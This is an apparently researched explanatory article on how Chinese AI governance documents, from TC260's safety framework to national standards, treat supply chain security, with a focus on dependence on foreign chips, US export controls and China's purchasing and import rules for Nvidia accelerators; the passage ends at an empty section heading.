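# Supply Chain Security Risk in Chinese AI Governance

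## What does the Chinese framework mean by supply chain security risk?

In Chinese AI governance, supply chain security risk is chiefly the danger that foreign governments will cut China's AI industry off from the chips, software and tools it buys abroad. Officials and state media often call this danger a "chokepoint" (卡脖子, literally "to seize by the neck"). Its best-known official statement is a three-sentence clause in the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) (the Framework), issued by National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260). TC260 drafts China's cybersecurity and AI safety standards and sits under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), by Sheehan and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, calls the CAC the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI.

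An AI system is built on several layers of components that its developer gets from others. The bottom layer consists of AI accelerators, chips built for training and running models, such as Nvidia's H20 and H200 or Huawei's Ascend. Programmers use a chip through its maker's software, such as Nvidia's CUDA, which is proprietary and which much AI code depends on. The next layer is a development framework, a software library for building and training models. PyTorch was developed at the American company Meta, PaddlePaddle at Baidu and MindSpore at Huawei. Developers then add smaller tools, training data and often a foundation model that another company has trained. Chips are much easier to withhold than open-source libraries, because every imported chip has to cross a border, while a company keeps its copy of any library it has downloaded.

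The Chinese word translated as "security" is anquan (安全), which covers both safety (the absence of accidents) and security (the absence of hostile acts). Translators into English have to choose between them. For an earlier document from the same committee, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used "safety" in the title of its translation, while TC260's own English title used "security". A Chinese list of anquan risks can therefore include both chatbot errors and export bans under a single concept, although export bans seem out of place when the list is read in English.

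### The clauses of version 1.0

TC260 divided AI risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise in its use. The supply chain clause, 3.1.3(c), is in the first group. TC260 wrote that the AI industry "relies on a highly globalized supply chain" and warned that some governments might use "unilateral coercive measures", such as limiting exports or blocking access to technology, and so "maliciously disrupt the global AI supply chain". This would create a risk of "supply disruptions for chips, software, and tools".

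The clause names no country, though US export controls on AI chips were nearly two years old when the framework was published. It covers only supply disruptions caused by a state's hostile decision, although a fire at a chip plant, a supplier's bankruptcy or a shortage would also stop deliveries. TC260 did not object to export controls in general. Under clause 4.1.2(f) of the same document, anyone who provides AI models or algorithms abroad should comply with export control requirements, presumably China's own.

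It is odd to classify this risk as "inherent". TC260 traced AI risks in general to technical flaws and to misuse, abuse and malicious use, but an export ban is neither a flaw in an AI system nor a misuse of one. TC260 did not explain the classification. It may have counted everything a system is made from as part of the system, which would make dependence on a foreign chip a weakness of the AI itself.

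Under the matching technical measure, 4.1.3(d), developers, service providers and users should "fully consider" the supply chain security of their chips, software, tools, computing infrastructure and data sources. This recommendation is vague. TC260 did not mention stockpiles, second suppliers or any estimate of how long a company could run without new deliveries. Developers, providers and users should also track hardware and software vulnerabilities and repair them promptly, which is concrete but does little to help a company that can no longer get chips.

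A table at the end of the Framework, in which TC260 pairs each risk with its remedies, has the same mismatch. TC260 lists tracking and repairing flaws as a remedy for the cut-off of supplies. For a separate risk called "defects and backdoors", for which patching would be the natural remedy, it lists disclosure, labelling and the protection of platforms that host several models. Both risks share a governance measure, clause 5.5, titled "To strengthen AI supply chain security".

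In clause 5.5, TC260 proposed to share knowledge, release AI technologies under open-source terms and "jointly develop AI chips, frameworks, and software". It wanted the industry to build an open ecosystem and "enhance the diversity of supply chain sources". The clause does not call for buying Chinese products. It mentions neither domestic substitution (国产替代), the policy of replacing imported products with Chinese ones, nor "self-reliant and controllable" (自主可控), the usual slogan for that policy's goal.

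Replacing foreign suppliers with Chinese ones does not always increase diversity. A company that buys all its accelerators from one foreign firm gains a second source if it adds a Chinese supplier, but it still has only one if it drops the foreign firm and buys everything from Huawei. The clause does leave room for substitution, because a new Chinese supplier is also a new source and the clause does not specify who the partners in joint development should be. The cooperative tone may also partly reflect the intended audience. TC260 issued the Framework in English as well as Chinese and presented it as a contribution to China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic proposal. Sheehan and Singer considered this for version 2.0 and still judged the document to be mainly domestic. Clause 5.5 is best read as the part of Chinese policy that TC260 chose to put in a safety document. China's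 procurement rules are much less even-handed about where chips come from.

Under clause 6.3(e), the last relevant clause, users in key sectors (government departments, critical information infrastructure, and areas that directly affect public safety and health) should improve their network and supply chain security to keep attackers from breaking into their AI systems or stealing important data, and to avoid interruptions to their business. TC260 gave no equivalent instruction in its guidelines for model developers or service providers, although these companies buy thousands of accelerators. Hospitals and ministries mostly buy finished systems and have little say over the chips in them.

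The framework is not binding. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on Chinese technology policy, describes version 1.0 as a governance "toolbox" rather than a new hard law. Sheehan and Singer say the same of its successor, which they compare to the voluntary risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute. They expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards and regulation much faster than the United States would.

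### Interruption and compromise

These texts use "supply chain security" to cover two different risks. Supply interruption is loss of access to chips, software or tools, for example through export controls. Component compromise is a flaw or backdoor in a chip, library or model that is still being supplied. Clause 3.1.3(c) covers interruption. In clause 3.1.3(a), which covers compromise, TC260 warned that interfaces, feature libraries, toolkits and execution platforms may contain vulnerabilities or deliberately planted backdoors.

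A company notices an interruption the day an order fails to arrive, but it may never notice a compromise. It can hold stock, line up other suppliers or rewrite its code for another chip to deal with interruptions. Audits, tests and patches are its measures against compromise.

Official guidance in Australia and New Zealand centres on compromise. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, the edition from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, goes through data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. The typical dangers are poisoned data, hidden backdoors and malicious code, which reach an organisation inside things it has willingly installed. British work has a similar emphasis. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), an Oxford research report with support from the UK's Laboratory for AI Security Research,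 starts from supply chains that have become "globally distributed and increasingly opaque", and from the gaps in accountability that follow. (It is research, and does not speak for the British government.)

The two outlooks differ on globalisation. The Oxford researchers see a supply chain spread across many countries as part of the problem, because nobody can see all of it, while TC260 considers a global chain normal and desirable and sees the problem as a government breaking it. Much of this difference probably arises because the United States, which controls many of the most important chips and much of the software, is an ally of Britain and Australia and a rival of China.

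TC260's remedy, open-source software, is a sensible hedge against interruption, since a foreign government cannot easily take back code that anyone may copy. But a company that uses a lot of code from strangers has more places where a backdoor could be hidden. TC260's later documents discuss this risk at length.

### The earlier duty to assess supply

TC260 had already addressed the continuity of chip supply in its *Basic Safety Requirements* (TC260-003), published on 29 February 2024, six months before the Framework. CSET's introduction to the translation describes the supply chain clause as a notable addition to the October 2023 draft. The drafters therefore added this clause on hardware between October and February, to a document largely about training data and chatbot answers.

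In clause 7(e), TC260 set out two provisions for the computing systems that a provider uses for training and inference (running the finished model). The provider "shall" assess the supply chain security of the system's chips, software, tools and computing power, with a focus on "supply continuity and stability". The chips "should" support secure boot (a start-up check that lets a device run only software with a valid signature), a trusted boot process and security verification. TC260 defined provisions with "should" as recommendations that do not affect the overall result. For hardware, it therefore made the check on continuity compulsory and the protection against tampering optional, which is roughly the reverse of the Australian and New Zealand emphasis.

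TC260-003 is a technical document, not a law. It gets its force from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. TC260 wrote its requirements to support those measures. A provider that files its service with the authorities should assess itself against the requirements and submit the assessment report.

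An imaginary company in Hangzhou has trained a chatbot on 2,000 imported accelerators and wants to offer it to the public. It may do the assessment itself or hire a third party. For clause 7(e), its staff list the accelerators, CUDA, PyTorch and some rented cloud capacity. They find that the company has enough spare chips for about a year, that any new order depends on a foreign export licence, and that moving to Ascend chips would take months of rewriting code. The company then has to decide what to write in the report about these worrying findings.

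Each provision gets one of three results: "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable". On a plain reading, the company can write "conforms" because its duty was to assess the continuity of supply, and it has done so. TC260 set no minimum for how secure the supply must be, although it set thresholds elsewhere. At least 90 percent of sampled chatbot answers must be free of the listed risks, and companies cannot use a source of training data if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or unhealthy. The company does have to attach enough supporting material, which here might mean contracts, stock records and the analysis itself. An official could take a stricter view and ask what the company intends to do about its single supplier, but the clause does not require the company to address this. The clause also does not favor Chinese chips, and a competitor that trains on Ascend would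 have to make the same assessment.

Suppose the accelerators also lack a secure boot function that the company can verify. The company records "does not conform" for that item and gives the reason. Since the item is only a recommendation, the overall conclusion can still be that the service fully meets the requirements. If the company skipped the supply assessment altogether, it would have to record a failure on a compulsory item, and the overall conclusion would drop to "partially met". TC260 did not set out what the authorities should do with such a report. At least three responsible people sign an in-house assessment: the legal representative, the person in charge of the whole assessment and the person in charge of its legal part. At the least, the clause puts a dependence on foreign chips in a written report that goes to the company's leadership and the regulator.

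### What the national standard left out

In April 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued a national standard on the same subject, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025. TC260 proposed and administers the standard, which according to CSET is based on TC260-003. It took effect on 1 November 2025. Its requirements, in sections 4 to 6, cover training data, models and safety measures. The standard and TC260-003 treat the supply chain quite differently.

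| Subject | TC260-003 (February 2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity of supply of chips, software, tools and computing power | Compulsory assessment, 7(e) | No clause |
| Secure boot in chips | Recommendation, 7(e) | No clause |
| Security audits of development frameworks and code | Compulsory, 7(i) | Compulsory, 5.1(b) |
| Inspection of the model for backdoors | No clause | Compulsory, 5.1(c) |
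| Backups of data, models, frameworks and tools | Compulsory, 7(i) | Compulsory, 6.6 |

"Compulsory" here means that the text uses "shall". The standard as a whole is voluntary, since the T in "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, but it is meant to support filing, testing and evaluation, which gives companies a practical reason to follow it.

Appendix B, which takes up more than half of the document, does not restore the missing clause. It contains test methods for each requirement, under which an assessor reads audit records for development frameworks, looks for evidence of backdoor checks and confirms that backup files exist. None of the methods covers where the accelerators came from or whether more are coming. Backups come closest to protecting against interruption. A company with its own copy of a development framework can keep working if the original is no longer available online, but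 backups cannot secure its future supply of chips.

Neither the standard nor CSET's notes on it give a reason for the omission. It may not be significant, since other provisions were dropped too, including a rule that a provider who builds on a third party's foundation model must choose one already on file with the authorities. The chip industry was still represented in the drafting, as Huawei's cloud company and Enflame, a Shanghai maker of AI accelerators, are listed among the drafting organisations of both documents. The drafters may have thought that chip supply belonged in industrial policy, or that yearly reports of supply problems would not be useful, but there is no evidence for either explanation. As a result of the omission, a provider that works only from the national standard has no duty to assess its chip supply.

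The remaining duties may also be weaker in practice than they appear. CSET questions how enforceable the standard's stricter measures are, given the "cutthroat competition" among Chinese AI companies and how quickly they release models.

### Versions 2.0 and 3.0

The Framework has been updated twice. Version 2.0 appeared on 15 September 2025. The CAC's announcement, which Geopolitechs reproduces in English, classes it as a TC260 technical document, so it is no more binding than version 1.0. The main changes were structural. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, the office that follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies, reports that the new version adds a third class of risks, called "derivative", which includes job losses and energy use. It also reports a scale of five risk levels and safety guidelines arranged by stage of a system's life. Version 1.0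 arranged its guidelines by audience: developers, service providers and users.

The reported additions on the supply chain mostly concern security compromise. Geopolitechs lists open-source and supply chain security together among the governance measures, and mentions checking third-party tools for vulnerabilities during deployment. Sheehan and Singer highlight new passages on open-source models, whose defects can spread to every product built on them. They find the proposed remedy, stronger assessment of how these defects spread, unsatisfying. Version 1.0 already had a short clause on security flaws that pass from a foundation model to the models derived from it. None of these three accounts reports a change to the clause on foreign supply cut-offs.

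Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the state news agency Xinhua's website, TC260 produced it under the CAC's guidance with help from research institutes, companies and specialised bodies, including the CAC's own data and technology support centre. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says it aims to build a practical consensus on preventing AI risks, which is again the language of guidance. The new dangers in the preface are automated cyberattacks, harm that spreads from networks into the physical world, and AI that speeds up its own improvement; they do not include foreign supply cut-offs. Version 1.0 gave supply chain security its own numbered measure. None of the five main headings in 3.0's governance chapter, which cover such matters as top-level design and regulatory sandboxes, names the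 supply chain, so any measure on it now comes under a broader heading.

央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's national state radio, nonetheless describes version 3.0 as widening the framework's focus from single technical steps to the whole process of data, algorithms, models, applications and supply chain. Version 1.0 had already covered all five, so this is a change of emphasis at most. The report also quotes Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology support centre, who sees gaps in compliance testing and wants routine professional tests for polluted training data, the strength of safety guardrails and backdoors in open-source components.

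## Why is dependence on foreign technology treated as a security risk?

Chinese leaders were calling imported technology a danger at least eight years before TC260 wrote the idea into an AI document. In *Speech at the Work Conference for Cybersecurity and Informatization*, China's leader, Xi Jinping (2016), called foreign control of core internet technology "our greatest hidden danger". He argued that an internet company that imports its core components has built its house on another person's foundation, and that the house may fall however large it is. The Chinese text, quoted by the news site 浙江在线 (2016), contains the phrase 受制于人 ("under the control of others"), which writers on AI still use.

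Xi did not explain in that passage who might withhold the components, or why. An example came two years later, on 16 April 2018, when the US Commerce Department imposed a seven-year ban on American companies selling to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. It accused ZTE of lying about how it had disciplined staff involved in illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American chips and stopped its main operations within a month. The ban ended in July, after ZTE agreed to a $1 billion fine and put another $400 million in escrow.

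A single government order had stopped ZTE, a major company, within weeks. ZTE could have avoided the ban, which was a penalty for breaking a settlement, but Chinese leaders drew a broader lesson about dependence on foreign technology. Xi spoke on technology policy again on 21 April, five days after the ban, and China Policy's *Xi offers blueprint for cyber development* links the nationalistic tone of that period to Western sanctions on ZTE and Huawei. According to *Xi Jinping Puts ‘Indigenous Innovation’ and ‘Core Technologies’ at the Center*, from Stanford University's DigiChina project, Xi then toured high-tech facilities, called for "self-reliance" and praised what China had achieved in industrial isolation during the Cold War.

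The same year, Science and Technology Daily, a state newspaper, made the general worry about core technology more specific by running 35 articles on technologies that China had to import, such as lithography machines, chips and operating systems. A later CSET study of the series identified Japanese and European suppliers as chokepoints, as well as American ones.

### The Cybersecurity Review Measures

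This worry became law in April 2020, when the CAC and eleven other agencies issued the Cybersecurity Review Measures (translated by DigiChina). Operators of critical information infrastructure, such as banks, power companies and telecoms companies, must report a purchase of network products for review if it could affect national security. These products include high-performance computers, servers and cloud services, so a bank's order for AI servers could fall under the rule.

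Under Article 9, reviewers consider whether someone could use the product to control infrastructure or steal data, how a halt in supply would harm the operator's business, and "the risk of supply disruptions due to political, diplomatic, and trade factors". The article therefore treats compromised components and interrupted supply as two ways a purchase can endanger the country. It also mentions the "diversity of sources", the remedy TC260 proposed for AI four years later.

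Unlike the Framework, the Measures carry penalties. An operator that skips a required review, or uses a product that failed one, must stop using the product and pay between one and ten times its purchase price. Under Article 6, operators should also get suppliers to promise not to cut off products or support "without reasonable grounds". That promise would give little protection against an export ban, because an American supplier would have to obey its own government. Operators therefore have to judge the political risk before they buy, which is presumably why Article 9 includes it.

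DigiChina's analysts thought the criterion would call into question any product whose supply chain falls under US jurisdiction. A CAC official denied that reviews would discriminate against foreign products. They can both be right, since the text treats all suppliers alike but few governments besides the US were restricting sales to Chinese companies. The agencies did not set out how to weigh the factors, so reviewers can be strict or lenient as policy requires. Summaries by the law firm Bird & Bird and in LexisNexis' *Measures for Cybersecurity Reviews* show that later revisions kept the criterion and the stated purpose of supply chain security.

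### The American controls on AI chips

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI accelerators and the machines needed to make advanced chips. It justified the rules by saying that China was using such chips to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to speed up military decisions. It also cited human rights abuses. A year later it extended the rules to weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to stay under the first limits, and in December 2024 to the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need.

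According to *全球人工智能治理趋势* (姚, 江 and colleagues, 2026), a report from a think tank at Fudan University in Shanghai, the department described its policy as "small yard, high fence" in a 2024 notice. The report says the goals listed in the notice include limiting certain countries' ability to develop their own advanced AI and chip industries, which goes beyond denying China a product. A country that cannot build a chip industry has to keep importing chips, so the controls would also prolong the dependence that makes them effective.

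American policy has been erratic since. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a "diffusion framework" for chip exports worldwide, and the Trump administration dropped it that May. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes the next changes. In January 2026 the Commerce Department moved some chips for China, including Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Officials also drafted a new worldwide rule under which buyers of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips could have had a conditional exemption, and larger buyers would have needed prior approval. For more than 200,000 chips, the buyer's government would have had to give security assurances and the buyer's side to invest in American AI. The administration had withdrawn the draft by 13 March.

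The Fudan analysts conclude that chips have become resources that Washington can allocate in return for political and economic alignment. Saif Khan, a former Biden official, lent this view some support when he worried that the draft's global scope would serve as leverage over allies "rather than for security". But the draft never took effect, and the US also has real military concerns. Maxwell Roberts of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, opposed the January relaxation because US officials can hardly verify where chips go once they reach China, and the sales could speed up China's military modernisation.

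环球时报's *美国收紧对华AI芯片限制，中国为何反而打开技术大门？* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, says in its headline that the United States is tightening its restrictions again. On 10 November 2026, several members of Congress called for stricter licensing, tracking of chips after sale and more controls on equipment. Nvidia had also reportedly asked some cloud companies to agree that at least 51 percent of their services would go to non-Chinese customers. Neither is a new export rule, but a Chinese company ordering accelerators for delivery in two years cannot know which rules will apply then, and this uncertainty is a problem even when sales are legal.

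### The argument from dependence

The argument as applied to AI is that AI needs large amounts of computing power, the key inputs come from a few foreign suppliers, and a foreign government can withhold them. By this reasoning, dependence is a danger even while deliveries continue.

Xi and the CAC speak for the state here, as does TC260, with less authority. In April 2025 Xi led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's top leadership. The headline in the party newspaper, People's Daily, cited in *超越二元论* (祁, 2025), began with a call for self-reliance. The official summary named high-end chips and basic software as technologies for China to master. The fuller versions of the argument come from scholars, who do not set policy. 杨, 张 and 李 (Yang, Zhang and Li), who wrote *大国博弈背景下人工智能对全球产业链安全的影响与治理* (2024), are academics at Guangdong University of Foreign Studies. *坚持AI自主可控与开放合作并举*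 (2026) is a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily (经济日报), but two researchers at the Beijing Academy of Science and Technology wrote it.

Nobody disputes the first premise. Washington's military case for the controls rests on it too.

杨 and colleagues credit the United States with a leading position in the design, manufacture and packaging of chips, but a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, and a Dutch one, ASML, makes the lithography machines. The United States can still restrict foreign supply, because its export rules also cover many foreign products made with American technology. One decision in Washington may therefore cut off a Chinese buyer from suppliers in all three countries.

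The third premise was speculative in 2016 and is now a matter of record.

Every importer depends on someone, and most come to no harm, but 杨 and colleagues give two reasons to worry even before a cut-off. A dominant supplier can raise its prices, and it can set technical standards that suit itself. 经济日报 puts the penetration of AI in China's key industries at above 80 percent and argues that the weakness becomes harder to avoid as AI spreads further through the economy. Using Xi's phrase from 2016, it says that if high-end chips and underlying frameworks are 受制于人 (controlled by others), the industry has no basic guarantee of security.

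One counterargument is that the seller also depends on the buyer. Chip companies warned that they would lose billions of dollars if they could no longer ship to China, and 姚 and colleagues attribute the relaxation on the H200 to their lobbying, so commercial interest does restrain Washington. But the Fudan analysts think a complete ban would push China to develop substitutes faster, while limited sales of weaker chips could keep it behind for years at a lower cost to American firms. If they are right, even a supplier that keeps delivering can do lasting damage. The argument that dependence is a security risk is therefore hard to refute, because both bans and sales count as evidence for it.

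杨 and colleagues extend the case from computing power to data and algorithms, where the evidence is weaker. On data, they count 92 measures in 39 countries that require companies to store data locally. Such rules break up the world's data, but China has strict data rules of its own, and one foreign state could hardly cut off the supply. On algorithms, they could cite a large American lead in 2023, when the United States produced 61 leading models and China produced 15. By March 2026, however, the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one, according to figures in the report by 姚 and colleagues.

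### Why development frameworks count

It is less clear why 经济日报 put "underlying frameworks" next to chips. Chinese companies would keep their copies of an open-source framework such as PyTorch whatever Washington ordered, but somebody would have to keep adapting the code to the new chips and kinds of model that appear every few months. The foundation that runs PyTorch belongs to the Linux Foundation, an American non-profit, so people outside China make most of the decisions about what goes into the official version.

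In October 2024, developers of the Linux operating system removed several Russians from the list of people responsible for parts of the code, citing compliance requirements. The Russians could still use and copy Linux, but they had lost their say in its development. If the same happened to Chinese developers of PyTorch, they could start their own version, but they would have to maintain it alone, and it would slowly diverge from the version that everyone else writes for.

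CUDA is a harder case because Nvidia owns it. Code written for CUDA has to be adapted before it can run on a Huawei chip. In 环球时报, Li Yuxuan, a scientist at the Chinese AI company ModelBest (面壁智能), compares the chip to an engine and the software to the gearbox and the road. A model's work consists of basic operations called operators, and engineers have to write versions of them that use each type of chip well. Writing these by hand can take months or even years. As a result, says Zhu Qigang of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Chinese chip makers adapt to each model after it comes out and are always a step late because others set the pace.

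The framework is a weak chokepoint on its own, but it strengthens the chip as a chokepoint, because a company that wants to replace its Nvidia accelerators must also replace or rewrite the software around them. In 2016, Xi cited a similar pairing, Microsoft's Windows with Intel's chips, as an alliance that Chinese companies lacked. The Fudan analysts describe a group in the Trump administration that favours wider chip exports partly because they would strengthen the software ecosystem around CUDA.

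This part of the dependence may shrink quickly. Li says AI can now generate and tune operators in days instead of months. His company makes a tool that does this, so he has an interest in saying so, but the tool is open source and anyone can test it.

### Is this a hazard of AI at all?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still object that TC260's clause describes trade policy, since nothing in it depends on how an AI system behaves. Researchers at MIT seem to have read the clause that way when they classified it for their AI Risk Repository, a database of risks from published frameworks. PromptRiskDB's *Risks from AI systems (Risks of supply chain security)*, a copy of the entry, puts the clause under socioeconomic and environmental risks, in the subdomain "competitive dynamics". It lists the cause as human and intentional, with the harm coming before deployment. Chinese scholars often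 draw the same line. 姚 and colleagues discuss export controls under great-power competition and the gap between rich and poor countries, while their chapter on AI safety risks covers loss of control, deception by models, weapons, pathogens and deepfakes.

One argument for treating dependence as a security risk rests on the Cybersecurity Review Measures and on the broad meaning of the word anquan, which covers both safety and security. If a hospital's AI system fails, patients can be harmed whether the cause is a hacker or a missing spare part. Losing a foreign supplier can also create ordinary safety problems, for example when an operator keeps running software that no longer gets security updates or switches to a new chip in a hurry.

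This is persuasive for systems already in use, but less so for the AI industry's growth. TC260's clause is largely about growth, since in it TC260 warns of "development obstacles". Under an export ban, a company can keep using the accelerators it owns but can't buy more, so it trains smaller models or trains them later. A government may reasonably call that a threat to national security, but it is not a safety risk "inherent" in AI, so the objection succeeds on this point.

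### Self-reliance and openness

The other objection is that China cannot pursue self-reliance and also call for open global supply chains. Chinese officials have long known about this tension. In 2016, Xi described two camps, one that wanted to abandon foreign technology and start afresh and one that wanted to build on what others had developed. He found both "a little too absolute". He proposed sorting technologies into four groups: those China can import if they are secure and controllable, those it can import and improve, those it can develop with others, and those it must develop alone. Only the most crucial belong in the last group, because in his view they cannot be bought. An official speech on cyberspace policy, published in English by China Daily (2025), also calls for a balance "between openness and self-reliance".

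Sorting technologies this way removes the contradiction in principle, but the outcome depends on who decides which technologies are crucial, and Xi gave no test for that. If a technology becomes crucial once a foreign government might withhold it, every new export control moves more products into the last group, and China becomes less open to foreign technology without anyone in Beijing having chosen that.

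Much of the openness in recent Chinese writing is openness to foreign users of Chinese technology. 经济日报 recommends releasing Chinese models and frameworks as open source, which gives away some technical advantage but brings feedback from developers and a place in the global ecosystem. 环球时报 reports on a course in Beijing in October 2026 for 47 university teachers from 34 countries, who studied compilers, operators and distributed training. The organisers also plan to help some universities obtain Chinese chips. This kind of openness fits well with self-reliance because it enlarges the market for Chinese technology, but it does not help foreign companies sell accelerators in China.

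杨 and colleagues, who are the most open about the drawbacks of self-reliance, warn that if every country builds its own computing system, the world will get duplicate construction, excess capacity and incompatible standards. They accept that self-reliance can make a country's own supply safer, yet nearly all their proposals are for cooperation, such as a multilateral framework for sharing computing power. That would help China only if the countries with the best chips agreed to share them, and 杨 and colleagues do not explain why those countries would. In his speech, Xi set a more practical limit, warning that a country that pursues absolute security regardless of cost takes on a heavy burden and may lose sight of more important things. Later writers quote this warning much less than his line about hidden danger.

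## What has China done to replace foreign chips and software?

The Chinese government has told some buyers to stop purchasing foreign chips, held up imports of Nvidia accelerators, pressed AI companies to support Chinese chips and put large sums into its own chip industry. It has published its laws and plans, but most of the purchasing and import rules are known only from news reports citing unnamed sources, so their exact wording and scope are uncertain.

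| Measure | Whom it binds | How it is known |
|---|---|---|
| Micron decision, May 2023 | Operators of critical information infrastructure | CAC notice |
| At least half of chips from Chinese makers, 2025 | Publicly owned data centres | Press reports |
| Only Chinese AI chips, late 2025 | New data centres with any state funding | Press reports |
| Case-by-case approval of H200 purchases, 2026 | Companies that import the chips | Press reports |
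| "AI Plus" policy, August 2025 | Ministries and local governments | Published State Council document |
| Supply chain security regulations, April 2026 | Mainly ministries, with some duties for companies | Published State Council decree |

### Rules on purchasing

On 21 May 2023 the CAC announced that products from Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips, had failed a cybersecurity review. It told operators of critical information infrastructure to stop buying them. The CAC said the products had serious cybersecurity problems that posed a major risk to the infrastructure's supply chain, a concern about compromised components rather than a supply cut-off. It published no technical evidence, and the US Commerce Department said the restrictions had "no basis in fact". Washington had imposed its chip controls seven months earlier, so retaliation is a plausible motive.

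The Micron decision still allowed operators to buy foreign chips, such as those from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. But it did lasting damage to Micron, and Reuters' *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025) links it to the company's later decision to leave China's server chip market.

Later purchasing rules favoured Chinese suppliers directly. In March 2024 Shanghai published a plan for Chinese chips to make up more than half of the chips in its AI computing centres by 2025. The South China Morning Post reported in August 2025 that officials had extended a similar requirement to publicly owned data centres across the country. This rule fits the Framework's call for diverse sources fairly well because it still allows foreign suppliers.

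The guidance that Reuters reported three months later went much further, requiring new data centres that had received any state money to use only Chinese AI chips. If a project was less than 30 percent complete, its owner had to remove the foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. One private company had planned a project with Nvidia chips in a northwestern province but had to suspend it before construction began.

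The 30 percent cut-off makes some economic sense, since a company can still change the power supply, cooling and software of a half-planned data centre without wasting much work. The two sources did not name the agency behind the order and were unsure whether it applied nationwide. It could cover many projects, because most Chinese data centres have received some state funding, and AI data centre projects have drawn more than $100 billion of it since 2021. A private company can presumably avoid the rule by declining state funding.

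### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China after the US export rules of October 2023 and kept it weak enough to sell there without a licence. In April 2025 the US government required a licence anyway. It relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. The CAC cited calls in the US Congress for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating its chips and shutting them down remotely. A remote shutdown would combine two supply chain risks, hidden features and loss of access, because a foreign government could use a hidden feature to disable chips that China had already paid for. Nvidia denied that its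 chips contain backdoors or kill switches and argued that such features would help hackers.

The CAC did not publish any test of an H20, so the allegation remains unproven. The CAC had reason to ask, since American legislators were proposing to track chips. The questioning also served China's industrial policy. Reuters reported that the Chinese government discouraged large technology companies from buying advanced Nvidia chips that year on security grounds, while showcasing a data centre that ran entirely on Chinese ones.

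The H200 is considerably more powerful, and the US government had barred its export to China. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales to approved customers, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications individually. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, Nvidia brings them into the United States, and the US government charges a 25 percent tariff before they go on to China. By May the government had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

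Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of Nvidia's H200 chips to China so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Every purchase needed approval from China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

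Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, reported on 9 July that the Chinese government would begin letting selected companies buy limited numbers of Nvidia H200s if they explained why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. Analysts told her that the aim was to ease a shortage of chips for training advanced models while Chinese manufacturers caught up. Officials wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference, and approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, according to a report cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

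ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries, roughly 10,000 chips each, in August. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reports that the United States allows each company up to 100,000 chips. If all ten approved buyers had the full allowance, China was prepared to let in less than a fifth of the chips the United States had licensed. Regulators told buyers to keep most of the rest in Hong Kong, which does not have the electricity to run them.

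AsiaOne reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage there by early November. An eight-chip H200 server on the mainland's unofficial market cost more than 6 million yuan, about three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that they could buy legally. The import controls were meant to end dependence on Nvidia, but they had reduced purchases of one Nvidia product and increased demand for another.

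ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that on 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting remote access to advanced American chips. Chinese companies had been renting such chips in data centres abroad. A day later Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed H200-type chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth there the previous quarter. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. American officials do not seem to have been holding up the licences, since The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler had been pressing his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

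For most of 2026, the Chinese government did more than the American one to keep licensed H200s out of Chinese data centres. TC260's clause on supply disruptions covers only coercion by foreign governments, but engineers face the same shortage whichever government causes it. Beijing accepted that shortage in the hope of developing a domestic supply. The new American rule makes the shortage harder to manage, because companies can no longer count on renting abroad the chips they can't import. *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba have both warned of delays.

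### Software for Chinese chips

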